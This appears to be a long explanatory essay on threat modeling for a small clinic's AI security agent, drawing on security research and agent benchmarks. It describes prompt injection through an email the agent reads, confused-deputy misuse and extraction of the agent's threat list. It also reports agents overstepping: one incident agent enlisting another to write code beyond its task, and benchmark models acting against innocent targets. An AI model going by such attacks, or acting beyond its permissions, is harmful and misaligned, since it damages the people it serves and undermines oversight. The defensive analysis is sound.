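Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, argue that safety and security specialists have the same job, which is to prevent losses. They extend a safety method to security and call it STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security). Analysts look first for the vulnerable states that lead to losses, and for whatever in the system's structure allows it to enter them, rather than for threats.

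At the clinic, the analysts would start by agreeing on the unacceptable losses, which might be that private information gets out, the clinic can't see patients, or it permanently loses records. They would then name states that could lead to these losses, such as having no backup that anybody can restore. Next, they would diagram who controls what. The manager instructs the administrator, who configures the backup program, and reports flow back the other way. The analysts would then look for control actions that could put the clinic in a vulnerable state. They would work out only at the end how each action might come about, by accident or on purpose.

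A control action can go wrong in four ways. The clinic's AI agent also takes control actions, so the analysts can examine them the same way they examine a technician's.

| What goes wrong | Pausing the nightly backup | Cutting the supplier's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody does it when it causes harm | The technician pauses it while the old backups are expiring | The agent mistakes a harmless export for theft, and booking stops |
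| Nobody does it when it is needed | The backup runs during an update and saves damaged files | The agent lets the bulk copying continue |
| It happens too early or too late | The technician pauses it after the update has started | The agent acts after the last record has gone |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The technician forgets to restart it | The agent keeps booking offline after the supplier has explained |

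The last column includes both the harm the supplier might do and the harm the agent might do by reacting badly. An ordinary list of threats to the clinic would probably leave out the agent's own mistakes, such as stopping the administrator's migration.

With this method, the manager can list all the losses without listing their causes, so nobody has to think of the burst pipe in advance. In *System Security*, Winstead and colleagues similarly define security as freedom from conditions that may lead to the loss of assets. An agent that knew only the losses might notice them as late as one watching for "any unauthorized loss of data", but an agent that also knows the vulnerable states can check for those before a loss occurs. For example, a clinic can be without a usable backup for days before it needs one, which gives the agent time to notice.

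The list of losses can also have gaps. None of the three losses covers a patient's record that still exists but no longer mentions an allergy. An engineer using STRIDE would probably catch this under tampering, so it is worth checking a list of losses against STRIDE's six categories. Young and Leveson suggest that their approach may suit complex systems. The argument here for closing the list of losses but leaving the causes open is based on how the method works, not on evidence that agents do better with it.

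### Threat models for AI agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has adapted threat modeling to agents. Its guide, *Agentic AI* (2025), uses the same four questions, except that the last one asks about a "good enough" job. The guide warns that methods such as STRIDE are based on traditional software vulnerabilities and must be expanded for AI. It diagrams a typical agent, with a model, tools, memory and outside services, and considers what can go wrong with each part. One threat it lists is the "confused deputy", an agent that has more access than the person using it and can be tricked into misusing that access. At the clinic, a receptionist who isn't allowed to export the patient database might persuade the agent to do it.

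*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives a shorter list, with named incidents for six of its ten entries. The entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. These are mostly threats to the agent or from it, whereas the manager's closed text lists threats to the clinic, so neither list can replace the other. If an attacker hid the instruction "stop the backups" in an email that the agent reads, OWASP's list would cover the attack under goal hijacking, but only the clinic could say how much the backups matter.

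MITRE ATLAS is another widely used catalog. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes it as a list of adversaries' tactics and techniques against AI-enabled systems, modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog for conventional computer systems. An engineer can go through such a catalog and ask whether each technique would work on the system at hand, but no catalog is complete, and an entry doesn't show how likely or serious a threat is. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) adds that a known threat may not have been tested. The 22 attack studies it examined mostly tested single agents, through their prompts, memory and tools.

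Threat modelers increasingly treat the agent as a possible attacker too. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had experts rank areas of security work. Threat models of AI systems attacking the infrastructure they run on came fifth for cost-effectiveness, and permission frameworks for agents came third for importance.

Anthropic's security team concentrates on what an agent can reach and do. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, lists four questions the team asks about a proposed agent and applies them to one that helps staff respond to technical incidents. The answers for the clinic's agent would be much more worrying.

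| Question | Anthropic's incident agent | The clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it read? | None, only the company's own logs and messages | Probably some, since a patient booking online can type text that ends up in the calendar's logs |
| What can it do, and on whose behalf? | Read logs, send messages and draft documents under its own account | Lock accounts, stop programs, cut connections and message staff, under an identity nobody has specified |
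| How much damage could it do if it were misaligned? | Post mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel | Take the database and the calendar offline |
| Can people see what it does? | Yes, every action reaches the security monitoring system | Only if somebody keeps a record and reads it |

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the incident agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived. It then messaged another agent, which could write code, and asked it for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton concludes that security teams should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on what they believe the current model can't do.

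The limits worked, but the original analysis had missed a risk in letting the incident agent send messages and create documents. The agent used a message to get a code change written. Clinton acknowledges that this increased the damage the agent could do, although a human still had to review the change before it reached the live system. Similarly, the clinic's agent could have a large effect with only permission to message staff, if the administrator cuts connections whenever it recommends doing so.

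### What carries over to an agent's instructions

An asset inventory, a set of trust boundaries and a list of assumptions all describe the clinic. They are equally accurate whether an engineer or an agent reads them, so they should also work well in an agent's instructions. With an inventory, the agent doesn't have to guess what "the clinic's systems" includes. If the manager describes the trust boundary around the supplier, the agent can know that the supplier may change bookings but has no reason to copy them all.

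A manager who gives an agent assumptions should also say what to do when one proves false. A Common Criteria evaluator takes assumptions as true, and an agent might do the same and never check them. The agent might also read too much into a false assumption. If the manager writes "The administrator announces all maintenance in advance", the agent could conclude that an unannounced migration must be an attack. The added instruction might simply be to ask the administrator.

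Threat lists don't carry over as easily to instructions for AI agents, because designers use them to decide what to build. If a list includes the threat "somebody poses as the supplier", designers might add a one-time login code, which works even if everyone later forgets the entry. They might also decide that guarding against the threat isn't worth the expense. A pointless entry wastes a few minutes, and they can add a missing one at the next review.

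An agent reads the same entry while the system is running, when it can lock an account, stop a program, cut a connection or message somebody. It may take "protect the calendar against anyone posing as the supplier" as permission to lock the supplier out after one unusual login. Under Common Criteria, countering a threat can mean making backups, buying insurance or removing the attacker. Designers can take weeks to choose among such options, but the agent may have to choose within seconds, and it can't tell from the phrase "protect against" which ones the manager would accept.

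Copying a raw STRIDE list into the agent's instructions would make this worse, because engineers generate entries freely and expect to cross many out. The supplier's route into the calendar alone would give the agent seventeen possible reasons to act. "Denial of service" could easily match the administrator's migration, which pauses the backups and may slow everything else.

Missing entries cause the opposite problem. Hernan and colleagues tell designers to repeat the analysis until they are comfortable with the threats that remain, so a gap in the list means the analysis is unfinished. An agent given the same list may assume its duty covers only the listed threats and ignore the supplier's copying.

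A capable agent might still read the list the way designers do. In the survey by Tobia and colleagues, most people extended a company's ban on dogs and cats to a rabbit, and Anthropic's incident agent went beyond its task without being asked. But the manager would be relying on the agent to guess what the list is for, and could easily write instead, "These are the threats we have thought of so far. Watch for others too. Nothing on this list gives you permission to act." A separate sentence would then need to say what the agent may do, such as "You may lock accounts; ask before anything else."

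Somebody also has to keep asking Shostack's last question, "Did we do a good job?", after the agent starts work. Clinton warns that a risk register reviewed every quarter can't govern systems that change faster than people can document new risks. Even a small clinic's inventory goes out of date. When the migration finishes, the old server will still hold a copy of every patient's record. Unless somebody adds that server to the inventory, the agent may guard only the new one.

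## How much a threat list leaves out

A threat list has gaps even when trained people draw it up with these methods, and researchers have measured the gaps. Some security engineers think that listing threats is the wrong approach. Marcus Ranum, who designed early firewalls, called it "enumerating badness" in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). Ranum pointed out that a typical antivirus program recognized more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate applications. Analysts were counting between 200 and 700 new threats a month, so nobody could finish the list of viruses. Ranum proposed listing the legitimate applications instead, which anyone could do, and letting nothing else run. This blocks even a virus that nobody has seen before, because the computer doesn't have to recognize it.

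Gary McGraw, a software security consultant, backed Ranum in a magazine column that November and noted that employers already treat people this way. They define a receptionist's job by its tasks, such as answering the phone and sorting the mail, and almost never add a rule against signing merger papers.

Most of the replies accepted the principle but doubted that many people could apply it. Dinis Cruz (2005), a security consultant writing on a mailing list, objected that the owners of most fairly complex systems can't list valid activity because they don't know in detail what it looks like. Miessler added that many administrators run systems that other people wrote and can barely get patches installed. Cruz also defended listing bad activity as a stopgap. If developers need two weeks to fix a flaw on thousands of machines, and the attack doesn't resemble normal traffic, a rule that blocks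 the attack can protect those machines within hours.

In *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, Schneier argued that the choice between listing what to allow and listing what to block depends on the setting. An office door opens only for people with a key, while a casino admits everyone except the people in its black book. A whitelist suits a computer in a hotel lobby, which needs a browser and a few common programs. Schneier thought whitelists made little sense for general-purpose computers, whose uses vary too much, but he expected them to spread to those computers anyway.

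### Listing the good at the clinic

The clinic's agent is more like the hotel computer, because the manager can list what it may do and whoever sets up its tools can withhold everything else. That blocks harmful actions nobody thought of, such as deleting old backups to save space. Cruz's objection still partly applies, because the manager has to know which actions the agent needs. But leaving one off the list usually causes only a delay while the agent asks.

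The manager can't restrict events in the world in the same way, because no setting stops a pipe from bursting or an administrator from forgetting to announce a migration. A list of normal events can only help the agent sort what it observes. Ranum used this kind of sorting in a firewall product in 1994 and called the method "artificial ignorance". The software discarded every log entry known to be uninteresting and treated the rest as interesting. It found errors that Ranum would never have thought to look for.

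At the clinic, this filter would falsely flag the migration and could miss real threats made up of normal events. The supplier reads appointments all day, so an agent that discards each reading as normal will discard the bulk copying too, unless the list also specifies how many readings are normal. The filter would also miss the receptionist reading a neighbor's test results, since that lookup appears normal in the log. So even with a list of good events, the clinic still needs some account of what could go wrong.

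### How many threats people find

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how completely people find threats with STRIDE, a method that uses six threat categories. The researchers taught STRIDE to 57 final-year master's students in computer science over three years of the same course. In the first two years, ten teams of about four students analyzed a system for publishing digital newspapers, which had about 50 pages of documentation. Each team had a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Two experts decided which entries in STRIDE's published threat catalog applied to the system, then checked the teams' reports against the catalog.

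On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), but a team found only 36% of the threats that applied (recall). The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. In the third year, four more teams analyzed a version of the system that already had some security controls, and their precision was 76% and their recall 31%.

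The participants were students, and professionals might do better, although these students had more training in the method than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly got. The 36% may be too high, because the experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the catalog. Threats missing from the catalog didn't lower anyone's score.

Teams that spent longer didn't find more threats, and the students didn't seem to realize how many they had missed. A manager who has worked through the six categories may likewise think the list is complete when many threats are still missing. Asking a second person is probably more useful than asking the first to keep going. If two people each find 36% of the threats and their omissions are unrelated, together they will find about 59%. Scandariato and colleagues saw no threat that teams consistently missed, which suggests that different teams' lists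 would complement each other.

### Detection rules and new attacks

A clinic's list also ages, as new attacks appear that it doesn't describe. In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) tested this with Snort, a widely used program that compares network traffic with rules describing known attacks. Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort using an old official set of rules, and 183 of the attacks were newer than the rules. Snort detected 17% of the newer attacks on average, and 54% of the other 173, which its rules could in theory have covered. After examining how easily an attacker could evade the rules that worked and how often those rules would raise false alarms, Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate for new attacks at 8.2%.

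Snort's 17% detection rate for new attacks contradicts a common belief that such systems can't detect any. New attacks often reuse parts of old ones. Joel Esler (2013), who worked at Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, wrote that its rule writers quite often found that an existing rule already covered a new vulnerability. The 54% is just as relevant to the clinic, because listing a threat doesn't guarantee that a system will recognize it. Snort missed nearly half of the attacks that somebody could already have written a rule for.

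Holm's percentages can't predict how well the clinic's agent would do, because a language model matches by resemblance. They do suggest that an old list remains partly useful, and that its coverage of new threats depends on how closely those threats resemble the old ones.

### Threat models written by language models

The manager could also ask a language model to draw up the list. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested this on two practice applications, a cloud service and a bank, that their developers had deliberately filled with security flaws. The applications had 70 known flaws between them, so recall could be measured without relying on an expert's list of threats. The study compared the team's own tool, which used GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE from a fixed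 library. Both tools used diagrams and descriptions of the applications, but not the list of flaws.

| Tool | Cloud service (7 flaws) | Bank (63 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| GPT-5 tool, diagram only | 7 | 46 |
| GPT-5 tool, with some documentation | not needed | 54 |
| GPT-5 tool, with more documentation | not needed | 52 |
| GPT-5 tool, last two results merged | not needed | 58 |

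At its best, the GPT-5 tool covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93%), while Microsoft's covered 39 (56%). Microsoft's tool did well on conventional flaws in managing users' sessions but missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support. Snort had the same problem with new attacks, because a fixed library contains only the types of threat that someone has added to it.

Adamov and colleagues didn't penalize either tool for irrelevant threats, so a tool could raise its score by listing more. Practice applications mostly contain well-known types of flaw, and GPT-5 may have seen these applications in training, although the team renamed them. The result is good evidence that a model can recall known kinds of threat and apply them to a system's diagram, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar threats.

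Merging the two results for the bank helped less than it would have if their omissions were unrelated. One result missed 9 flaws and the other missed 11. By chance, they would have had only one or two missed flaws in common, but they had five. Running a model again is therefore no substitute for asking a person who thinks differently.

Other comparisons have been less favorable. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) compared threat models by human novices and experts with 56 that six tools had produced for two applications that log people in with biometric data. The tools did poorly, and worst on the threats that experts found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (2025) tested three models, o1, o3 and Sonnet, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models lacked the experts' depth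 and reliability but proposed some plausible threats that weren't on the reference list. Developers have since released stronger models, so these findings probably understate what a model could do for the clinic now.

Such findings also show why recall is hard to measure. If a model suggests a plausible threat that the reference list omits, the reference list may be incomplete. Models can replace the human judges, but, as *ThreatForest* (2026) acknowledges about its own results, a model judge may miss the same threats as the model whose list it grades. The project's panel of model judges scored within one grade of a judge from a different model family 97.6% of the time, but that figure would not reveal a threat that both families overlooked.

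### Gaps in the AI threat catalogs

A manager who starts from a published catalog inherits its omissions. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) compares MITRE's ATLAS catalog with other records of attacks on AI. Of the 93 distinct threats the researchers collected, 26 came from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database, which records real failures and misuse of AI systems, and 55 from research papers. The threats they found missing from ATLAS included stealing a commercial language model by querying it, leaking private data that a model had memorized in training, and refining an attack by repeatedly asking the target model to compare candidates.

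The 93 threats can't be used to calculate what share of threats ATLAS covers, because the counts only show where the team found each one. A threat taken from a research paper may still match a technique that ATLAS describes in other words. A language model also did much of the extraction from more than 300 articles. The named omissions are more informative because researchers had known about the first two for years.

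In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) proposed adding 17 classes of threat to OWASP's guide to systems in which several agents work together. They judged that the guide partly covered seven of these and didn't cover the other ten. Many arise between agents that are each working as intended. Suppose the clinic added a second agent to check each decision to lock an account before the first agent acts on it. The second agent might inherit the power to lock accounts, or it might approve a decision because the first agent sounded confident. In one proposed class, a defense causes the problem, when a filter that cleans up messages between agents removes a detail the receiving agent needs.

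These proposals describe what could happen and are deliberately not limited to recorded incidents, so the table of 17 doesn't show how much harm the gaps have caused. Anyone can also lengthen such a table by dividing a class in two, so the number of missing entries is a poor measure of a list. It would be more useful to know how likely the next incident is to be of a type the list lacks.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

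Statisticians can use past incidents to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents. Alan Turing devised it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a group of clinics has pooled records of 200 incidents, and 14 types appear only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a type that nobody in the group has seen is about 14/200, or 7%.

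You can see why this works by setting aside each of the 200 incidents in turn and comparing it with the other 199. The incident set aside is of a new type only if none of the others shares its type, which happens exactly 14 times in 200.

The algebra gives the same answer. If a type has probability p, the chance that it occurs exactly once in n independent incidents is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once. Dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that an incident is of a type that didn't occur in the previous n − 1 incidents. With 200 incidents, the difference between n and n − 1 hardly matters.

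The estimate doesn't show what the unseen types are or how many exist. It also depends on how finely the clinics divide incidents into types. If a burst pipe, a fire, a power cut and a break-in each occurred once, they count as four of the 14. If the clinics group them as "damage to the building", they become one type seen four times, and the estimate falls to 10/200, or 5%. The incidents are the same, but a list with the broader entry would cover more. Because 14 is a small number, chance alone could easily move the estimate by a couple of percentage points.

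Software testers use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. In fuzzing, a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Even if a million random inputs have caused no failure, the next one still might. Testers can treat each path through the code as a type. If 20 paths were each taken by only one of the million inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 in a million. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) argue that the chance of reaching new code is a good upper limit on the chance of finding a first bug.

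Böhme and colleagues also found that estimates designed for random inputs put the risk substantially too low for many modern fuzzers. These fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and vary them to reach more, so the inputs no longer come from a fixed distribution. A tester who trusted the estimates might stop when the campaign needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The researchers developed new estimates that account for how these fuzzers adapt.

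### Attackers who know the list

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the last 200, regardless of what is on the list. That is reasonable for burst pipes and forgotten backups, and fairly reasonable for criminals who send the same ransomware to thousands of businesses, but not for an attacker who has read the clinic's list, who will pick something that isn't on it.

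Suppose the clinics' list includes every type seen so far, and that one incident in ten comes from an attacker who knows the list and can always find a way around it. The other nine in ten have a 7% chance of being a new type. The overall chance that the list misses an incident is then 0.9 × 7% + 10%, or about 16%, and for the informed attacker it is 100%. A record of past incidents can correct for this only if it includes enough attackers of that kind. George Tubin, a strategist at the security company Trusteer, made a similar distinction in response to the debate between Schneier and Ranum. He said that listing known threats can work against mass attacks, because defenders can update the list more cheaply than criminals can change their software, but works poorly against someone who spends a long time preparing an attack on one large company.

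A small clinic may never attract such an attacker, but keeping its list private would be an easy precaution. The agent reads the list as text, and someone might persuade the agent to repeat it.

The estimate also fails when the clinic changes. Before the clinic had an agent, nobody could harm it by hiding instructions in text for the agent to read. The 200 past incidents would include no such attack, however carefully the clinics had recorded them, so the 7% would not reflect the new risk. The clinics could instead count only incidents since they started using agents, but they would have far fewer. The same problem arises when attackers gain new capabilities, for example if AI makes it easy to imitate the manager's voice on the phone.

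### Frequent gaps and expensive gaps

A list can omit many types of threat and still prevent most of the harm if it includes the common ones. Suppose that 150 of the clinics' 200 incidents were ransomware, stolen passwords or accidental deletion, the three types on the manager's list. The list would cover three quarters of the incidents, even though a STRIDE analysis might reveal dozens of types it omits. A short list is also quicker to check and easier to keep up to date, so there is a good case for starting with one.

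The share of incidents a threat list covers can differ greatly from the share of harm it covers. If 150 of 200 incidents are on the list and cost $2,000 each, and the other 50 cost $1,000 each, the list covers 75% of the incidents and about 86% of the cost. If one of the unlisted incidents is instead a burst pipe that destroys a server room and its backups, at a cost of $600,000, the list still covers 75% of the incidents but only about 32% of the cost.

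| | Listed types | Other types | Share covered by the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Cost without the burst pipe | $300,000 | $50,000 | 86% |
| Cost with the burst pipe | $300,000 | $649,000 | 32% |

The Good–Turing estimate counts a ruined server room and a misprinted label equally, so it would be the same with or without the expensive pipe. Recall, as Scandariato and colleagues measured it, also ignores cost.

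Analysts can deliberately search for high-priority threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two groups in an industrial case study, one that considered risk from the start and one that left it until the end. The groups were about equally productive, but the group that started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether each was feasible. The other group finished early and found more threats of medium and low priority. A simple count could have favored the second group's list, though the first group's would probably protect a clinic better.

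Most clinics will have no record of a very rare disaster, so the manager can't use past incidents to judge how often one will happen. Young and Leveson's approach of starting from unacceptable losses is more useful here because it doesn't require knowing how often each cause occurs.

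## How an agent with an open-ended goal decides what is a threat

Unlike a list, the instruction "Keep the clinic's systems safe" covers every threat. But the agent now has to do the work the manager did when writing the list, using the logs while an event is under way. It must infer what the system includes, what state is safe, what activity is normal, and what an unusual event means.

| What the agent must infer | Supplier copies appointment records | Administrator migrates the server |
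|---|---|---|
| What counts as the system | The calendar, though it may run on the supplier's machines | The database and the backups, but perhaps not a new server the agent has never seen |
| What state is safe | Appointment records stay private, or patients can book | Data stays where it is, and backups run every night |
| What is normal | The supplier reads about 40 appointments an hour, but today it reads 6,000 | Almost nothing moves at night, but tonight the whole database does |
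| What the event means | Theft, an export the contract allows, or a software fault | Theft, preparation for ransomware, or maintenance |

An agent with the closed text could have stopped at the first row, because the calendar isn't a listed asset. An agent with the open text can go on to notice the 6,000 records and suspect the supplier. The same reasoning leads it to suspect the administrator.

Suppose the agent scores each event by how far it departs from normal and flags everything above some threshold. The administrator's migration scores higher than the supplier's copying because it moves more data, at a more unusual hour, to an unknown machine, and also stops the backups. Any threshold low enough to flag the supplier will therefore also flag the administrator. To tell them apart, the agent needs facts that aren't in the logs, such as the supplier's contract and the administrator's plans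 for the evening.

### When "safe" can be checked

Computer scientists have had a precise notion of safety since the 1970s. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) used "safety property" for a statement that something will not happen and "liveness property" for a statement that something must happen. In one of his examples, one program puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b messages, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first program never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one, so the number of messages in the buffer, n, satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b at every step.

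*"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (Lamport, 1980) sums up a safety property as "something bad never happens". To state one, you need a predicate, GOOD, that is true when the system is in an acceptable state. The property is written INIT → □GOOD, where INIT means that the system starts properly and □ means "now and at all later times". The manager's open-ended instruction includes the "always" but doesn't define GOOD, so neither the agent nor anyone else can check whether the agent has kept the clinic safe until somebody specifies which states are bad.

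Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They treat a run of a system as an endless sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The bad thing must therefore happen at an identifiable point, but the definition puts no other limit on what counts as bad. Alpern and Schneider remark that good and bad things aren't well-defined concepts.

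The manager could write down two bad states for the clinic:

- An outside account has read more than 500 appointment records in an hour.
- The newest working backup is more than 36 hours old.

The supplier reaches the first bad state at the 501st record, and the agent can tell exactly when. The administrator's migration doesn't reach that state, because the administrator's account isn't an outside one. Although the migration pauses the backups for one night, it doesn't reach the second bad state either if the last backup finished early that morning and the next runs soon after the work ends. The agent therefore now treats the two events differently. However, a thief using the administrator's password could copy the whole database without reaching either state, so the manager would need to add more conditions.

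A condition must also concern something the agent can see. "Nobody misuses the appointment records" is a safety property, but the misuse would happen on the supplier's machines, so the agent would have no logs of it.

Some of what the manager wants is a liveness property rather than a safety property, such as "if online booking goes down, it comes back". However long an outage has lasted, booking could still return, so nobody can prove from a log that the agent has failed. Adding a deadline, as in "it comes back within an hour", makes this a safety property that the agent can check. The manager shouldn't leave such conditions out, because an agent could satisfy every "never" rule by switching everything off. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

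### Learning what is normal

If nobody names the bad states, the agent can look for unusual ones. Security engineers call this anomaly detection. Early systems learned what was normal for each user or computer and treated any departure from it as suspect. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives two main reasons to use anomaly detection: it might find attacks nobody has seen before, and it might find abuses of legitimate access that are hard to write into a policy. The supplier's copying, if it is an abuse, is of the second kind. One weakness is that an attacker can train the system to treat an attack as normal. A supplier who copied 50 records an hour this week, 60 the next and 70 the week after might never look unusual.

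Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why anomaly detection was rarely used in real networks despite its popularity with researchers. Their main answer is that machine learning is better at recognizing things like those it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector typically learns only from normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect. That works in a closed world, where the examples include everything normal, but a working network isn't one. At the clinic, a legitimate server migration may happen once in five years, so a record of an ordinary month won't include one.

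They give several other reasons. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Network traffic also varies enormously from hour to hour, even when nothing is wrong. Good test data is scarce because organizations don't like to share their traffic, so a detector that does well in the laboratory may have learned the peculiarities of one old dataset. There is also a "semantic gap", because a detector reports that something is unusual, while the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. The answer often depends on local rules that the detector was never given.

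Sommer and Paxson advise engineers who use the method to keep the task narrow and to begin with a clear idea of the threat they are looking for. This is close to telling them to write a short list of threats first.

A language model has an advantage over conventional anomaly detectors because it has read about migrations, backups and data theft. It can suggest what an unusual event might mean and what information would settle the question. This should considerably narrow the semantic gap between detecting an event and knowing what it means. The model can't close that gap at the clinic, because the facts it needs are in a contract in the manager's drawer and a plan the administrator hasn't written down.

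### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Axelsson works this out for a site with a few dozen workstations and a couple of dozen users, which produces about 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so about 20 of the million records are hostile.

At this site, a detector with 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% (one harmless record in a thousand) would flag about 20 hostile records and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

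By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is hr / (hr + (1 − h)f), where h is the share of records that are hostile, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Here h is 0.00002, so almost all alarms are false unless f is also tiny.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
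| 0.01% | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 20 | 66% |

Better recall hardly helps. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, lowering recall to 50% only reduces the share of alarms that are real from 2% to 1%. Grouping the records doesn't help much either. If the site treats every ten records as one event, the 0.1% rate gives 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so still only about 2% of alarms are real.

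Axelsson doubts that anyone would keep reading such alarms. No experiments had tested this for computer intrusions, but studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would no longer trust an alarm that was wrong half the time. Burglars have long known that it is best to set off an alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to ignoring it.

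The clinic's agent can filter out nearly all raw records and judge only the rest, but the same arithmetic applies to those. Suppose that 200 unusual events a month pass the filter and one is a real threat. If the agent always recognizes the real threat but misjudges 10% of the other events, it raises about 20 false alarms for each real one, so about 5% of its alarms are real. A clinic can tolerate 20 needless messages a month but not 20 needless lockouts, so the error rate it can accept depends on what the agent does when it believes there is a threat.

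All of this also applies to an agent with a closed list, because the formula doesn't depend on how the detector works and real threats are just as rare. However, a list can change the false-alarm rate. When Axelsson compared published tests, every anomaly detector had a false-alarm rate at least ten times the target of 1 in 100,000, while the best of the detectors that matched known attacks came close to the target. The evidence was thin, since the anomaly results came from a single study and the list-based detectors were tested on simulated traffic. The list-based detectors' recall also fell sharply for attacks that weren't on their lists.

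Axelsson was more pessimistic about lists in an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Axelsson doubted that even list-based detection could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching most intrusions, and warned that widening a pattern to catch more variations of an attack raises the risk of false alarms. A broad entry such as "any unauthorized loss of data" would therefore lose some of the advantage that a narrow one such as "ransomware" has.

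A narrow entry can raise false alarms too. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that sort security alerts, uses the term "benign trigger" for an alert in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment. The migration could easily trigger such an alert, since its paused backups look like ransomware. Clearing the alert requires local knowledge, so the easiest way for the manager to reduce false alarms may be to tell the agent about maintenance in advance.

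### How well models judge what they see

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models logs from 51 scenarios. Some contained a simulated attack, and 15 contained only harmless activity, such as system administration, software installation and web browsing. The models tended to report many kinds of harmless activity as attacks. Judging by their explanations, they were especially sensitive to odd names and large volumes of activity. Both clinic events involve large volumes, and a new server may well have an unfamiliar name.

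Several of the models did well at finding data being smuggled out of a system, with few false alarms, which is encouraging for the supplier's case. But the models flagged a lot of harmless activity on two other tasks, finding an attacker's means of staying in a system and finding an attacker's moves between machines. Those tasks were also named, so the results don't show that naming a threat is enough. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. For some models, a more compact version of the logs improved the results on every task.

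An agent may act on its suspicions if it has the tools to do so. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four models in charge of responding to a simulated break-in, with tools to search logs, isolate machines, block websites and reset accounts. Whenever a model acted, it correctly identified the real threat, but it often acted against something innocent too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 45% of its 40 episodes and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%. For each model, about half of the actions or fewer came after it had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target. GPT-5.2 typically took its first action at the fourth of 15 steps, and Sonnet 4.5 between the tenth and the eleventh.

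Newer models may well be more careful. Barnes also included a real attack in every episode, along with planted text meant to mislead the model, so the figures don't show how often an agent would act when the only unusual event is a migration.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) found the opposite tendency. Fewer than 1% of its runs on harmless cases ended in a verdict of "malicious", and some models tended to call cases uncertain. Part of the difference may be that Anand and colleagues' alert-sorting task required models to answer either "malicious" or "benign". The clinic's manager could tell the agent that "I can't tell" is an acceptable answer, though a person would then have to look into each of those cases.

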